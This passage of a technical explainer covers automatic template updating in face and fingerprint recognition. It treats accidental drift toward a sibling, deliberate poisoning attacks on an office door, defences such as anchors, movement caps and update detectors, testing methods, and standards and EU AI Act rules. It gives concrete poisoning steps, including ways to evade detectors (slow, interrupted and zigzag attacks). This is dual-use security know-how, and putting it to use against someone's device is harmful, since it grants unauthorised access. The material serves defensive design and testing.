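Face ID combines both routes and also discards a stored sample after a limited number of matches. This works well against a friend who borrowed the phone once, because nobody keeps matching against the friend's sample. Ines keeps matching against hers, and the phone can't distinguish her matches from Mara's. If the limit were 100 matches and she unlocked the phone five times a day, her sample would last 20 days. After that, she could renew it with one near miss and the passcode.

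Mara's sister Ines knows the passcode, so she can already open Mara's phone, but a stored sample of her face could still work after Mara changes the passcode. Apple does not list a new passcode among the events that make Face ID discard a sample, so Ines could keep opening the phone until her sample expires. She could also get into apps that accept Face ID. Apple tells these apps only whether authentication succeeded, so a banking app could not distinguish Ines from Mara.

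Android requires phones to delete biometric data when the user removes the PIN or password, but this requirement doesn't cover changing to a new one. Mara should therefore delete her face data and enrol again whenever she changes a passcode that others knew. Apple advises people worried about lookalike siblings to use a passcode instead of Face ID, which helps only if the sibling doesn't know the passcode.

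The manufacturer could narrow the near-miss range by raising its lower limit to 0.57. A phone with a clean template would then store Ines's face after only about 11% of her attempts. But it would also refuse to learn Mara's face if an injury had lowered her score to 0.55, even though the passcode route exists for such changes.

### Two traits that confirm each other

Checking a second biometric trait avoids relying on a passcode that users can share. In 2007, Roli, Didaci and Marcialis proposed co-update for systems that capture two traits, such as a face and a fingerprint. A confident match on one trait identifies whose sample the other is. If a user's face matches well, the system can store the fingerprint captured with it, even if a healing cut made that fingerprint score badly. Similarly, a good fingerprint match lets the system store an image of the user's face with a new haircut.

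Using a face match to confirm the user's identity before storing a fingerprint sample depends on the two matchers making independent errors. Suppose 10% of Mara's fingerprint samples are too dry to match. If dry skin is unrelated to her face score, about 10% of the fingerprints stored through good face matches will be dry, so the template covers that condition. But if cold weather dries her fingers and makes her wear a scarf over her mouth, the face matcher will fail on the days when the fingerprint template needs new samples.

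False matches on the two biometrics must also be independent. Siblings may resemble each other in both face and voice, so a false match on one makes a false match on the other more likely. Fingerprints differ even between identical twins, so it is better to pair a face with a fingerprint than with a voice.

Co-update can still spread an error from the weaker trait to the stronger one. If Ines's face matches Mara's face template in one attempt in a thousand, the system adds Ines's fingerprint to Mara's fingerprint template at the same rate. The next day, Ines's fingerprint may match, and the system may add another sample of her face. An operator can prevent this by using fingerprint matches to approve new face samples but never using face matches to approve new fingerprints.

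Ines got her face stored on the first evening by using the shared passcode. Android's limit for false acceptance is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. If that rate held for her finger, trying it once a day instead would give her about a 0.7% chance of getting her face stored within a year.

The operator could also require both traits to match before storing a sample of either. If the errors were independent, Ines would then succeed once in 50 million attempts. But the system would lose the main benefit of co-update, because it could no longer learn a trait that had changed too much to match.

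Both samples must come from the same person at the same moment. If Mara puts her finger on the sensor while her sister Ines is looking at the screen, the system will store Ines's face under Mara's name. Phones also produce few suitable pairs. Android strongly recommends asking for only one biometric per authentication, even on devices with two sensors. Co-update is therefore better suited to a staffed gate that captures face and fingerprints together than to a phone.

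### What liveness and quality checks add

Liveness detection matters more when templates change, because a photograph that passes once could add a sample to the template and help the next photograph pass. Apple uses a separate neural network to detect photographs and masks. Apple's attention check tests whether the user's eyes are open and looking at the device, which makes it harder to unlock a sleeping owner's phone.

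None of this shows whose face it is. Android's test protocol distinguishes three rates: spoof acceptance for copies of the owner's trait, impostor acceptance for deliberate imitation, and false acceptance for randomly chosen other people. Android's three security classes limit acceptance of spoofs and imitations to 7%, 20% and 30%. For faces, the protocol tests copies of the enrolled person and does not measure imitation separately. Ines is neither a copy of her sister nor a randomly chosen stranger, so a phone could meet every limit and still accept her as her sister.

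Liveness checks can also cause missed updates. Microsoft's *Windows Hello for Business* requires face sensors to reject fewer than 5% of genuine users when they run without anti-spoofing, but allows up to 10% with it. Microsoft warns that a stricter anti-spoofing setting may cause problems, especially in darkened rooms. If the rejections are concentrated there, an updating system will store few samples taken in the dark, which may be the ones its template lacks.

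A quality check looks for blur, bad light, closed eyes or a turned head. It would have helped on the evening when poor light first raised Ines's score to 0.60. The phone could have unlocked without storing the sample, so the mistake would not have affected the template. The check has to be separate from the match score, because a system that treats a high score as a sign of good quality is still doing self-update.

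In better conditions, Ines can provide a sharp picture, but its quality may even count against her. Mara usually scores about 0.80 in good light, so a clear sample at 0.55 means that either Mara's face has changed a lot or somebody else is holding the phone. A blurred sample with the same score could easily be Mara's, but it would make a poor addition to the template. The near misses most worth storing are therefore the clear ones, which also need the strongest outside evidence of who gave them.

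## Detecting, limiting and undoing bad updates

A passcode or a second trait reduces the number of wrong samples that enter templates, but some will still get in, especially if a relative knows the code. Other safeguards limit how much a wrong sample can change a template and help the operator find and remove it later.

### Caps on movement

The office door accepts any sample within 4 of the average of Mara's ten samples. Paul needed 20 altered samples to move that average from 10 to 18, and without further limits, he could submit them all in one night.

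For systems that have to forget old data, Kloft and Laskov suggest a large store as a compromise, because each update then moves the template less. With 100 stored samples instead of ten, Paul would need 200 altered samples, but the template would also need ten times as many samples to follow Mara's own changes.

Limiting how often the template updates spreads an attack over more time. If the door stores only one sample a day, Paul has to come back on 20 different days. Biggio and colleagues consider more than ten attempts unrealistic in many cases, because somebody would catch the attacker. But if the door stores the first sample it accepts each day, Paul only has to arrive before Mara. If it stores one at random instead, and Mara uses the door ten times for each of Paul's visits, his share of the stored samples is one in eleven. By Kloft and Laskov's formula for an attacker with a limited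 share, he can then move the average by only about 0.4, however long he continues.

The operator can also cap how far the average may move in a year. Suppose ageing shifts Mara's samples by 0.2 a year. A cap of 0.5 leaves room for this and would stretch Paul's attack to 16 years. A growing child might need a cap of 2, which would shorten the attack to four years. The cap works for a matcher that averages. It does little where one close match is enough to open the door, because Paul then needs only two stored samples, and in a large store they barely move the average.

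### A permanent enrolment sample

An anchor is a sample, or an average of several, that the system keeps unchanged from enrolment. The system stores a new sample only if it resembles both the anchor and the current template. Suppose the door stores a sample only if it lies within 4 of the current average and within 6 of Mara's enrolment average at 10. Paul can then get samples stored only up to 16, so the average can't exceed 16. The door opens for anything within 4 of the average, so it will never accept a sample beyond 20, and Paul's ordinary samples at 22 will always fail.

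The anchor restricts Mara in the same way. The table ignores the ordinary variation between her samples.

| Rule | Paul's attack | Mara's ageing at 0.2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | Never succeeds | The door rejects her after 20 years |
| Updates without limits | Succeeds after 20 altered samples | The template follows her indefinitely |
| Movement cap of 0.5 a year | Takes at least 16 years | The template follows her indefinitely |
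| Anchor with a limit of 6 | Never succeeds | Storing stops after 30 years, and the door rejects her after 50 |

With an anchor limit A and an access radius r, the template can come to accept samples up to A + r away from the enrolment average. Mara can change by that much before the door rejects her, and an impostor who starts within that distance may eventually get in. Raising the limit from 6 to 8 would keep the door open to Mara for another ten years, but Paul would then be close enough that he might eventually get in too.

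An anchor therefore needs a matcher that separates people well. In the Oxford poisoning experiment, FaceNet placed typical attackers only about 1.5r from their victims, so a safe anchor limit would have been below 0.5r. That limit would also exclude many of the owner's samples. If a stricter access threshold reduced r so that the same people were 2r apart, the limit could be almost r.

An anchor would interrupt the accidental drift of Mara's template toward her sister Ines. Suppose Mara's phone stores a new embedding only if its average similarity to the ten enrolment embeddings is also at least 0.60. Poor light could still cause the phone to store a first sample from Ines, with a chance of one in a thousand at each attempt. As before, that sample would raise her chance of unlocking the phone to 11%. But her chance of getting a second sample stored would remain one in a thousand, because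 the enrolment embeddings would not have changed.

The operator can renew the anchor by re-enrolling people under supervision. In Orrù's daily photographs, fixed templates kept working well for about five years, which suggests re-enrolling every five years as a cautious interval for adults' faces with an older network. Children need a much shorter interval.

### A delay before samples count

During a holding period, the system stores new samples separately and doesn't compare later samples with them. If the door holds samples for a week, everything Paul submits that week has to lie within 4 of the old average. He can move the average to 14 at the end of the first week and to 18 at the end of the second, so one night with Mara's badge is no longer enough. If she reports the badge missing in time, the operator deletes the held samples and the template stays as it was.

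Kloft and Laskov recommend a similar delay for their web-server program. It would collect new data for a period, such as 24 hours, until it had enough to estimate an error rate reliably. A busy server receives thousands of requests in that time, but an employee who uses the door 50 times a month would need ten months to supply 500 samples.

Adults age slowly enough that a delay of a few weeks makes no practical difference. But after an accident, Mara would have to use her identity card until the matcher could learn from her new samples, unless a guard confirmed them on the spot.

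### Reverting a run of updates

Limits apply to every sample, while a detector looks for patterns that suggest an attack. In *Adversarial biometric recognition*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2015) demonstrated template sanitisation, a detector for poisoned face templates. Russu, one of the researchers, gives its rule in a doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017). The system draws a region around the average from k updates ago. If the current average lies outside the region, the system restores the old average. Otherwise, it moves the centre of the region forward by one update.

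The rule assumes that genuine updates scatter and largely cancel out, while poisoned ones all move the average in the same direction. Suppose the office door uses k = 5 and a region of radius 1.5. Each of Paul's samples moves the average by 0.4, so after four samples the average has moved 1.6, and the door restores the average from before his attack.

If Paul knows the rule, he can place each sample 3 from the average instead of 4. Five samples then move the average by exactly 1.5, which keeps it inside the region, and the region shifts towards him. He reaches his goal with 27 samples instead of 20. Sanitisation therefore slows the attack, but only a permanent anchor limits how far the average can move in total.

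A lasting change in appearance can also set off the detector. Say Mara starts wearing heavy glasses, which shift her samples to 14. The door still accepts them, but five of them move the average by 1.64, so the door restores the old average. The next five have the same effect, so the average never adjusts to her glasses. Lovisotto and colleagues raise this objection, using the example of a man whose photographs with a moustache lie apart from those without one. They also note that the earlier work on sanitisation did not examine how many genuine updates the method would discard.

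### Watching for rejections of known genuine samples

Kloft and Laskov's program sets aside some requests known to be harmless. As it learns, it keeps measuring the share of these requests it would now reject. If the share exceeds a limit α, it restores an earlier safe state and pauses updating. A biometric system would do the same with genuine samples that were captured under supervision and kept out of the template.

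This check closes a gap in their earlier guarantee, which held only if the system accepted all genuine samples. With the check in place, an attacker who supplies a share ν of the incoming samples can move the average by no more than this, on average:

r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who supplies 5% of the samples and a 0.5% limit on rejections, the result is 0.058r. It would be 0.053r if the system accepted every genuine sample, so tolerating a few rejections raises the result only slightly.

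The researchers tested this on recorded web traffic, with 500 harmless requests set aside for the check. They judged 0.5% a reasonable limit for avoiding needless alarms. One simulated attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the new data and succeeded at 16%, close to the predicted threshold of 15.2%. These percentages don't apply to the office door, because that attack started only 0.18r outside the accepted region and Paul starts 2r outside it.

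The check is harder to use for a single person's template. If the operator sets aside 20 samples of Mara, one rejection is 5% of them, so the system can't test a limit of 0.5%. Lovisotto and colleagues object that a biometric system has no such set. An operator could collect one at enrolment, but it would go out of date. After 20 years of following Mara's ageing, the door's average would be at 14, and the door would start to reject her enrolment samples, which are at 10. The check would then raise an alarm even though the updates were correct.

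An attacker can avoid the check by leaving the owner's access intact, as in the Oxford experiment. Even where poisoning eventually locks the owner out, the warning may come late. In the early face experiment by Biggio and colleagues, five altered samples barely reduced how often the system accepted the owners.

### Checking whether updates point the same way

Lovisotto and colleagues designed their detector for attacks that the owner doesn't notice. It relies on the fact that every altered sample has to lead toward the attacker's face. If c is the owner's current average and xᵢ is the sample from update i, the system computes the difference between them, and then the cosine of the angle between two successive differences:

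Δᵢ = c − xᵢ

cos θᵢ₊₁ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ × ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the double bars stand for length. The cosine is near 1 when both samples lie in nearly the same direction from the average, and near 0 when their directions are unrelated. In two dimensions, with the average at (0, 0), altered samples at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.2) give a cosine of 0.99, while genuine samples at (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.3) give 0. If the cosine exceeds a threshold, the system removes the suspicious samples from the template.

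To find out how often genuine updates look suspicious, the researchers used 1,132,994 of them across the 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from their attack experiment. They grouped each victim's photographs by features that might shift an embedding consistently, such as a three-year age range, the angle of the head, facial hair or glasses. They then shuffled each group and compared neighbouring photographs. The table gives the detector's equal error rate, which is its error rate when the share of genuine pairs it flags equals the share of poisoned pairs it misses.

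| Genuine updates grouped by | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of the head | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All groups together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

Glasses roughly doubled the error rate. The researchers attribute this mainly to sunglasses, which are rare in the networks' training data, so the networks have not learned to ignore them.

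With the threshold from the last row, the detector caught over 99% of the simulated attacks at the second injection. At that point, the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's images without the altered glasses. The table suggests a lower detection rate, since two injections allow only one comparison and an average comparison misses 5% to 8% of poisoned pairs. The first two altered samples must have been easier to recognise than later ones, but the paper doesn't explain why.

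In daily use, the detector may raise more false alarms than it did in this test, which presented the photographs in random order. Shuffling separates photographs taken minutes apart, whereas successive unlocks often happen in the same light and at the same angle. Thresholds also transfer unevenly between networks. Applying the VGG16 threshold to ResNet-50 raised one of the two error rates to 13.9% overall and to 27% for glasses. Lovisotto and Eberz have published the code, so operators can measure the error rates on their own matcher.

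The detector compares only successive updates, so a patient attacker can easily evade it. If Paul submits one altered sample a day and Mara uses the door in between, each of his updates is compared with one of hers, and the cosines stay low. With averaging, her samples pull the template back, but with nearest-sample matching they don't set him back at all. The system could instead compare each update with all those of the past month, but this would cause more false alarms.

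In a space with hundreds of dimensions, Paul could also take a zigzag route by giving each altered sample a random sideways shift. If only half of each sample's distance from the average leads toward his own face, the cosine between two such samples drops from 1 to about 0.25, and the attack takes about twice as many samples. Printed glasses may not allow such fine control. The researchers tested the detector only against their original attack, so the 99% does not apply to an attacker who knows about the detector.

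A new beard or new glasses also shift successive samples in the same direction, so the detector blocks the updates that would have let the matcher learn the new look.

### What an alarm should trigger

Attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of a system's 10,000 checks involve poisoned samples, and the detector misses 7.7% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 7.7% of clean ones. It would catch about nine of the ten poisoned samples and raise about 769 false alarms.

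| | Checks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine updates | 9,990 | 769 |
| Poisoned updates | 10 | 9 |

Only about one alarm in 84 is real. A company whose 1,000 employees each add 50 samples a month would get about 3,850 false alarms a month, or nearly four per person. Nobody could investigate them all, and employees who received weekly warnings would soon stop reading them.

The operator could wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them from 769 to about 59 and still catch eight or nine of the ten poisoned updates. The actual reduction would be smaller because false alarms are not independent. For example, a user who starts wearing sunglasses will set off several in a row.

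The response to a single alarm should therefore do little harm if the alarm is wrong. The system can leave the flagged sample out of the template and still let the person in if the match was good enough. The template of an adult whose face changes slowly can easily do without one sample in thirteen. A detector with these error rates is useful as a filter, although the samples it discards will include many of the new looks that the template lacks.

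Repeated alarms for the same person justify pausing updates to that template and asking for a passcode or fingerprint at the next login. If the result supports the person's identity, the held samples can enter the template, which also solves the problem of the beard. If Ines might know the passcode, a clerk should look at the person before anyone releases the samples. Locking the account after every alarm would be a mistake, because it would mostly affect genuine users and give an attacker a simple way to shut somebody out.

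An attacker who knows how a detector works will adapt to it. Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) recommend that designers model the attacker and simulate the next attack before it happens. For a detector of bad template updates, this means testing slow, interrupted and zigzag attacks as well as the original one.

No newer detector for template updates seems to have replaced these three, and recent results from malware detection are not encouraging. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), an attack remained highly successful against most defences, even when the researchers removed the most suspicious 5% of samples in each class before retraining.

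### Restoring a clean template

Deleting a wrong sample from a template may not be enough, because it may already have led the matcher to accept others. In the earlier example, where the threshold grew with the template, Mara's samples at 10 and 12 led the matcher to accept a visitor's sample at 14, which led it to accept another from the visitor at 17 and one from Tom at 21. If the operator deletes only the sample at 14, those at 17 and 21 remain.

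To remove them as well, the operator needs earlier versions of the template and a record of where each sample came from, its provenance.

| Recorded with each sample | How the operator can use it |
|---|---|
| Time and device | To remove everything from the weekend when a badge was missing |
| Evidence of identity, such as a match alone, a passcode or a clerk | To review the samples with the weakest evidence first |
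| Scores against the template and the anchor | To find samples that only just passed |
| Network and thresholds in use | To repeat the decision under the same conditions |
| Template version that accepted the sample | To find samples that got in because of an earlier wrong one |

The operator returns to the last trustworthy version, leaves out the known wrong sample and reruns the update rule on the later samples in their original order. At the office door, with the threshold fixed at 2, the samples at 17 and 21 now fail because they are 5 and 9 away from Mara's nearest sample. A genuine sample at 13 is added again. Replaying the updates preserves more of Mara's recent appearance than simply restoring an old version. It also works for a running average.

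Storage is rarely an obstacle. With ten embeddings per template, twelve monthly versions for each of 1,000 employees need about 240 megabytes. Deciding which version to trust is harder. If Paul submits his 27 careful samples at a rate of one a week, the attack lasts about six months and every monthly version from that period is shifted toward his samples, so an older version isn't necessarily safe. If nobody knows when the trouble began, the operator should go back to the last version made under a clerk's supervision.

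The restored template may no longer match its owner, particularly if the owner is a child. Staff can check this at once by comparing it with a fresh supervised sample. If the match fails, the person has to enrol again. Staff should then check identity with a document rather than the suspect template, since the matcher may accept Paul as Mara. They should also end any open sessions, replace passcodes the attacker may know, and create a new anchor. Automatic updating should stay off until they know how the wrong sample got in, because otherwise the attacker can do the same thing again.

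The owner can often recognise mistakes that the matcher misses. If the phone showed Mara the images it had stored in the past month, she would spot her sister. But Ines can open the phone too, and could dismiss the message before Mara sees it. A notice about repeated alarms or a restored template should also go to an e-mail account or a second device that only the owner uses. It should include the times the suspicious samples arrived, so that she can remember who had the phone.

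### The privacy cost of keeping history

Each old template version that is kept is another one an attacker could steal. According to *Biometrics: Trust, but Verify* (2021), researchers have turned stored face, fingerprint and iris templates back into images with high fidelity, and templates also contain information about age and gender. A series of templates could show how a person's face changed during an illness. The provenance records also show when and where the person logged in, which an employer could misuse to track staff.

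Encryption reduces the risk, but an attacker may still reconstruct a template from accept and reject decisions, as in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*. Old template versions aren't needed for login attempts, so the operator can keep them offline and store the key elsewhere. This also avoids the slow calculations that some methods need to compare templates without decrypting them.

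Storing embeddings instead of images reveals less, but the owner can't look through the stored samples. A compromise is to keep images only during the holding period, when the owner can still object, and embeddings after that.

How long the history should last depends on how quickly the operator would discover a problem. If someone reviews the templates every three months, the last four monthly versions and the supervised enrolment are enough to undo most accidents. They would not cover all of Paul's six-month attack, but the operator could still restart from the clean enrolment version. Keeping every sample for ten years would help in very few more cases and would expose everyone in the database throughout.

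## Testing and approving a matcher that keeps changing

A matcher with fixed templates treats the same sample the same way every day, so an accuracy test at release stays valid until the users, cameras or software change. If the templates update automatically, ordinary use can make the result obsolete. A laboratory that tests Mara's phone right after enrolment will find that her sister Ines has a 0.1% chance of unlocking it. That figure is correct for the template created at enrolment, but a year later the phone may hold any of many different templates, some of which may contain samples of Ines.

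The tester therefore needs to follow each template's whole history, including the supervised enrolment, every later attempt in order, each decision to store or discard a sample, and the final template. The same samples in a different order can produce a different template, as in the office door example.

For each history, the tester can check whether an impostor has captured the template. The tester can reasonably count a template as captured if the system accepts more than half of one impostor's ordinary samples, the threshold the Oxford researchers used to count a poisoning attack as successful.

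### One set of scores, three verdicts

Even with complete histories, the way a tester calculates the error rate can change the conclusion. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* demonstrates this with a typing matcher and the eight-session dataset of 51 people. After the enrolment session, 30% of the samples came from impostors, at random points in the sequence, and the genuine samples stayed in time order. The system scored each sample before deciding whether to store it. The researchers ran the sequence ten times for each of two update thresholds, averaged the results, and calculated the EER in three ways that they had found in earlier studies:

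- for each session separately
- as the average of all sessions so far
- once, for the scores of all sessions together

Errors rose quickly under the first method, which suggests that the update rule works badly or that typing rhythm changes too fast. Under the second, the rise looked modest and the rule seemed to work fairly well. The third gave a single number, which isn't enough to tell whether ageing, a poor algorithm or poor data caused the errors. The looser update threshold gave the lower EER under all three methods. The charts in the researchers' slides on the study cover EERs from 16% to 26%.

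An invented series shows why the first two methods differ. Suppose the EER rises by two percentage points per session.

| Session | EER of this session | Average of all sessions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 14% | 12% |
| 6 | 18% | 14% |
| 8 | 22% | 16% |

The researchers advise against the single pooled figure but leave open whether the running average or the figure for each session is better. An operator should prefer the figure for each session, because when errors rise steadily, the running average shows only half the increase and so reveals the problem later.

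The EER can also completely fail to reflect a problem. If a new camera lowered every score by the same amount, a door with a fixed threshold would reject more genuine users, but the EER would stay the same. It is better to fix the threshold before the test and report the FMR and FNMR for each session.

The experiment also had no run without updates, so if the EER reaches 22% with updating, there is no baseline to show whether updating helped.

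### A procedure for testing histories

The following procedure avoids these problems:

1. Fix the network, the thresholds, the update rule and the limits for approval before collecting any data.
2. Enrol people whose data played no part in building or tuning the matcher.
3. Keep each person's genuine samples in time order and insert impostor samples at stated rates.
4. Run the sequence three times from the same enrolment: without updates, with the real update rule, and with perfect labels.
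5. At regular checkpoints, copy the template and score the copy on samples that never enter any template.
6. Report the results for each checkpoint and each person.

The genuine samples must cover enough time. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general standard for such tests, requires the interval between enrolment and testing to match the intended use, or to be as long as practicable if the interval in use is unknown. It also requires testers to keep samples that fail to match, since some products record only successful attempts.

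Errors in a long data collection can distort a test of updating. ISO/IEC describes a speech collection called KING, in which somebody had to take the recording equipment apart about halfway through. They reassembled it according to the wiring diagram, but its frequency response had changed slightly. In a test of updating, such a change would look like sudden ageing in everyone. Wrong labels are just as harmful. If the update rule stores one impostor sample in 1,000 but the testers mislabelled five samples in 1,000, most of the apparent impostor updates may be labelling errors.

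The choice and timing of impostors matter at least as much. If all genuine samples come first, the template already fits its owner well when the first impostor arrives, so the system looks safer than it is. If all impostors come first, the result will be too pessimistic for most users. A random order is more realistic for strangers. *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* also lists several ways to choose the impostors. These range from a different random person each time to the most similar person, who keeps trying until that person's samples run out. The last is closest to the situation in Mara's household.

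A tester could use strangers as impostors in one run and a sibling in another, and let the impostor make 1%, 10% and 50% of the attempts. In a further run, the sibling should have the phone alone for a whole weekend. Siblings rarely turn up in a test by chance, so the tester has to recruit them. The method of mixing genuine and impostor samples can alone change the result. When Giot and colleagues stopped removing genuine samples to make room for impostors, the average share of missed updates among 100 typists fell from 36% to 32%, with the same matcher and loose update threshold.

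Scoring a sample before the system can store it, as in the typing study, is a fair way to measure how often the genuine user is rejected. The researchers suspect that it gives much the same results as scoring a separate session, and prefer it because it is simpler. But it doesn't provide enough attempts by each impostor to show who can get in at a given moment. To measure that, the tester needs extra samples from the genuine user and each impostor from the same period, and has to score them against a copy of the template so that the test doesn't change the template's history.

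### Reading the results

The run without updates shows how much the template ages. The run with perfect labels stores every genuine sample and no impostor sample, using the same store size and replacement rule as the real system. Suppose that 300 histories with siblings produce these results after three years:

| | No updates | Real update rule | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempts rejected | 8% | 3% | 2% |
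| Impostor samples stored | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Genuine samples not stored | 100% | 35% | 0% |
| Captured templates | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The real rule gains five of the six percentage points that perfect labels would have gained, although it misses 35% of the genuine samples. One sibling could get in even without updates, so updating accounts for two of the three captures. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the template protects, so a school canteen might accept it but a bank should not.

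If a real update rule beats the run with perfect labels, the test isn't necessarily faulty, because noisy genuine samples can harm a template.

An average across all users can hide serious harm to a few of them. Suppose 100 templates each face 100 impostor attempts, and the system stores 100 of those 10,000 samples, or 1%. If each template receives one, most owners' new samples will soon replace it. But if all 100 go to the same template, its owner has lost the account. The tester should therefore also report how many templates contain any impostor sample, how many an impostor has captured, and the error rates of the worst-affected 5% of users.

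### How many histories a test needs

Suppose each history ends in a capture with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no capture in n histories is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, this chance would fall below 5% at n = 299. A tester who finds no capture in about 300 histories can therefore be 95% confident that the capture rate is below 1%. For small p, the required number of histories is roughly 3/p, which testers call the Rule of 3.

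| Capture rate to rule out | Histories needed, with no capture |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

Each capture observed in a test raises the number of histories needed. With one capture, a tester needs 473 histories to support a claim that the capture rate is below 1%. The three captures among 300 siblings in the example support only a claim that the rate is below about 2.6%.

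These numbers assume independent histories, which tests rarely have. ISO/IEC warns that the Rule of 3 overstates confidence in biometric results and that the number of people matters more than the number of attempts. A tester can run 51 people's samples in 50 random orders and get 2,550 histories, but they all come from the same 51 people. If one person in 100 has an easily captured template, there is a 60% chance that none of the 51 does, however often the tester repeats the run. Ten of the eleven datasets listed in *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* had 120 people or fewer in the studies that used them. Even with no captures, 120 histories would support only the claim that the capture rate is below about 2.5%.

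Nobody will recruit three million pairs of siblings. A tester can reduce the number by splitting the question in two, because a template that starts out safe needs a first impostor update before anyone can capture it:

P(capture) = P(first impostor update) × P(capture after a first impostor update)

To estimate the second factor, the tester plants one impostor sample in each template and checks whether the owner's samples displace it. If about 30,000 ordinary histories contain no impostor update, the first factor is below one in 10,000. If 300 contaminated templates all recover, the second is below one in 100. Together, these results support a capture rate below one in a million, at a joint confidence of at least 90%, with about 1% of the histories a direct test would need. The planted samples must resemble those that would get in accidentally, such as a sister's face in poor light, because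 a stranger's face would probably make recovery look too easy.

### What the testing standards do about adaptation

ISO/IEC's testing standard covers systems that adapt the stored reference after a successful match. It allows some ordinary use between enrolment and the test, but the tester has to decide the amount in advance and report it. Adaptation should be off during impostor trials. If the tester can't switch it off, the impostor trials must come after all genuine trials.

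This keeps impostor samples from distorting the genuine results, which is sensible for comparing products. But the genuine results then leave out the damage that impostor updates would cause in service. The standard also doesn't cover poisoning, because deliberate attempts to subvert a system are outside its scope. ISO/IEC corrected the text in 2024, and the current edition is now due for revision.

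The FIDO Alliance is an industry association that certifies login technology. Under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a vendor must tell the laboratory whether its product adapts templates and how many correct matches it needs to train them. The laboratory trains the templates on correct matches, then switches adaptation off for the test. The certificate therefore covers templates that have learned only from their owners, like Mara's before the phone stored any sample of Ines.

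Other rules in the same document suit a test of single comparisons but limit what it shows about updating. The laboratory may collect all samples in one visit, and the test group should not include identical twins. In the larger of the document's two tests for login devices, 245 people give 29,890 pairs. If no pair matches falsely, the FIDO Alliance calculates an upper limit of about 0.005% for false acceptance at 80% confidence. The same 245 people would supply only 245 independent update histories. With no captures, the upper limit on the capture rate would be about 0.7% at 80% confidence, or 1.2% at 95%.

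An operator reading a FIDO certificate should also check how many people were tested. The summary of requirements sets a limit of one false acceptance in 10,000 for levels 1+ and 2+, which need 245 people. A later paragraph assigns that limit to levels 2 and 2+, although level 2 needs only 25 people. The summary is more plausible, because 25 people give only 300 pairs, which is few for testing a limit of one in 10,000.

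The European standards body CEN has drafted a method for testing products that learn continuously. Its *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products* (working draft, March 2024) requires a full evaluation at the start and then repeated remote tests. The first repeat takes place after four days unless the manufacturer sets another interval. If the results are at least as good as the previous ones, the interval doubles. Otherwise it halves, to no less than 24 hours. The laboratory restores a backup after each test so that the test samples can't change the product.

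If results stay steady, the tests would fall on days 4, 12, 28, 60, 124 and 252. The last gap is more than four months, long enough for Paul to finish his 20-day attack on the office door several times. The laboratory also raises an alarm if results become half an order of magnitude worse than the initial ones, a factor of about 3.2. An FNMR of 3% could therefore rise to about 9.5% before the alarm. The draft's example gives the limit as 80%, probably a misprint for 8%.

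A bigger difficulty is that the repeated tests use only the laboratory's own data. The laboratory sends its dataset to the product, within a limit of one hour per test, and measures failures to capture and the FNMR at a fixed FMR. This would reveal whether a shared network had learned something harmful, but not whether Ines's face had entered Mara's template, because that template isn't in the laboratory's dataset. CEN defines the part under test as a set of software modules, and it is doubtful whether this includes each customer's template.

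Operators may also meet requirements from Common Criteria and NIST. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating product security, and the draft module by Biometric iTC contains requirements for detecting fakes at both enrolment and verification. In the United States, many online services follow NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*, the certification body Kantara now assesses services against the fourth revision, which adds requirements for detecting samples that an attacker injects electronically. Detecting fakes and injected samples does not keep out a relative who presents their own face to the camera. Whichever certificate a vendor presents, the operator should ask whether adaptation was on during the test and whose samples had trained the templates.

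### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn in service. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. Self-update fits this description closely. But the Act doesn't define "continue to learn", so it is debatable whether storing new samples counts when the network stays the same.

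Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For a door that updates its templates, the provider could document the update threshold, the size of the store, the anchor limit and the expected range of error rates. Template changes within those limits would then need no new assessment. A lower update threshold or a new network probably would, unless the documentation already covered it.

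Most of the systems discussed so far are not high-risk as biometric systems under the Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, covers emotion recognition, sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. The biometric entry therefore doesn't cover Mara's phone or an office door that checks a face against a badge, but it does cover a camera that searches a crowd for enrolled people. Other entries may still apply, for instance if the employer uses the door's records to evaluate staff.

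According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the original Act's high-risk duties for providers. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

A provider of one-to-one verification can still use the two articles as a guide. Documented limits on change help anyone who has to approve a system, even where the law doesn't require them.

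### What to log and when to suspend updating

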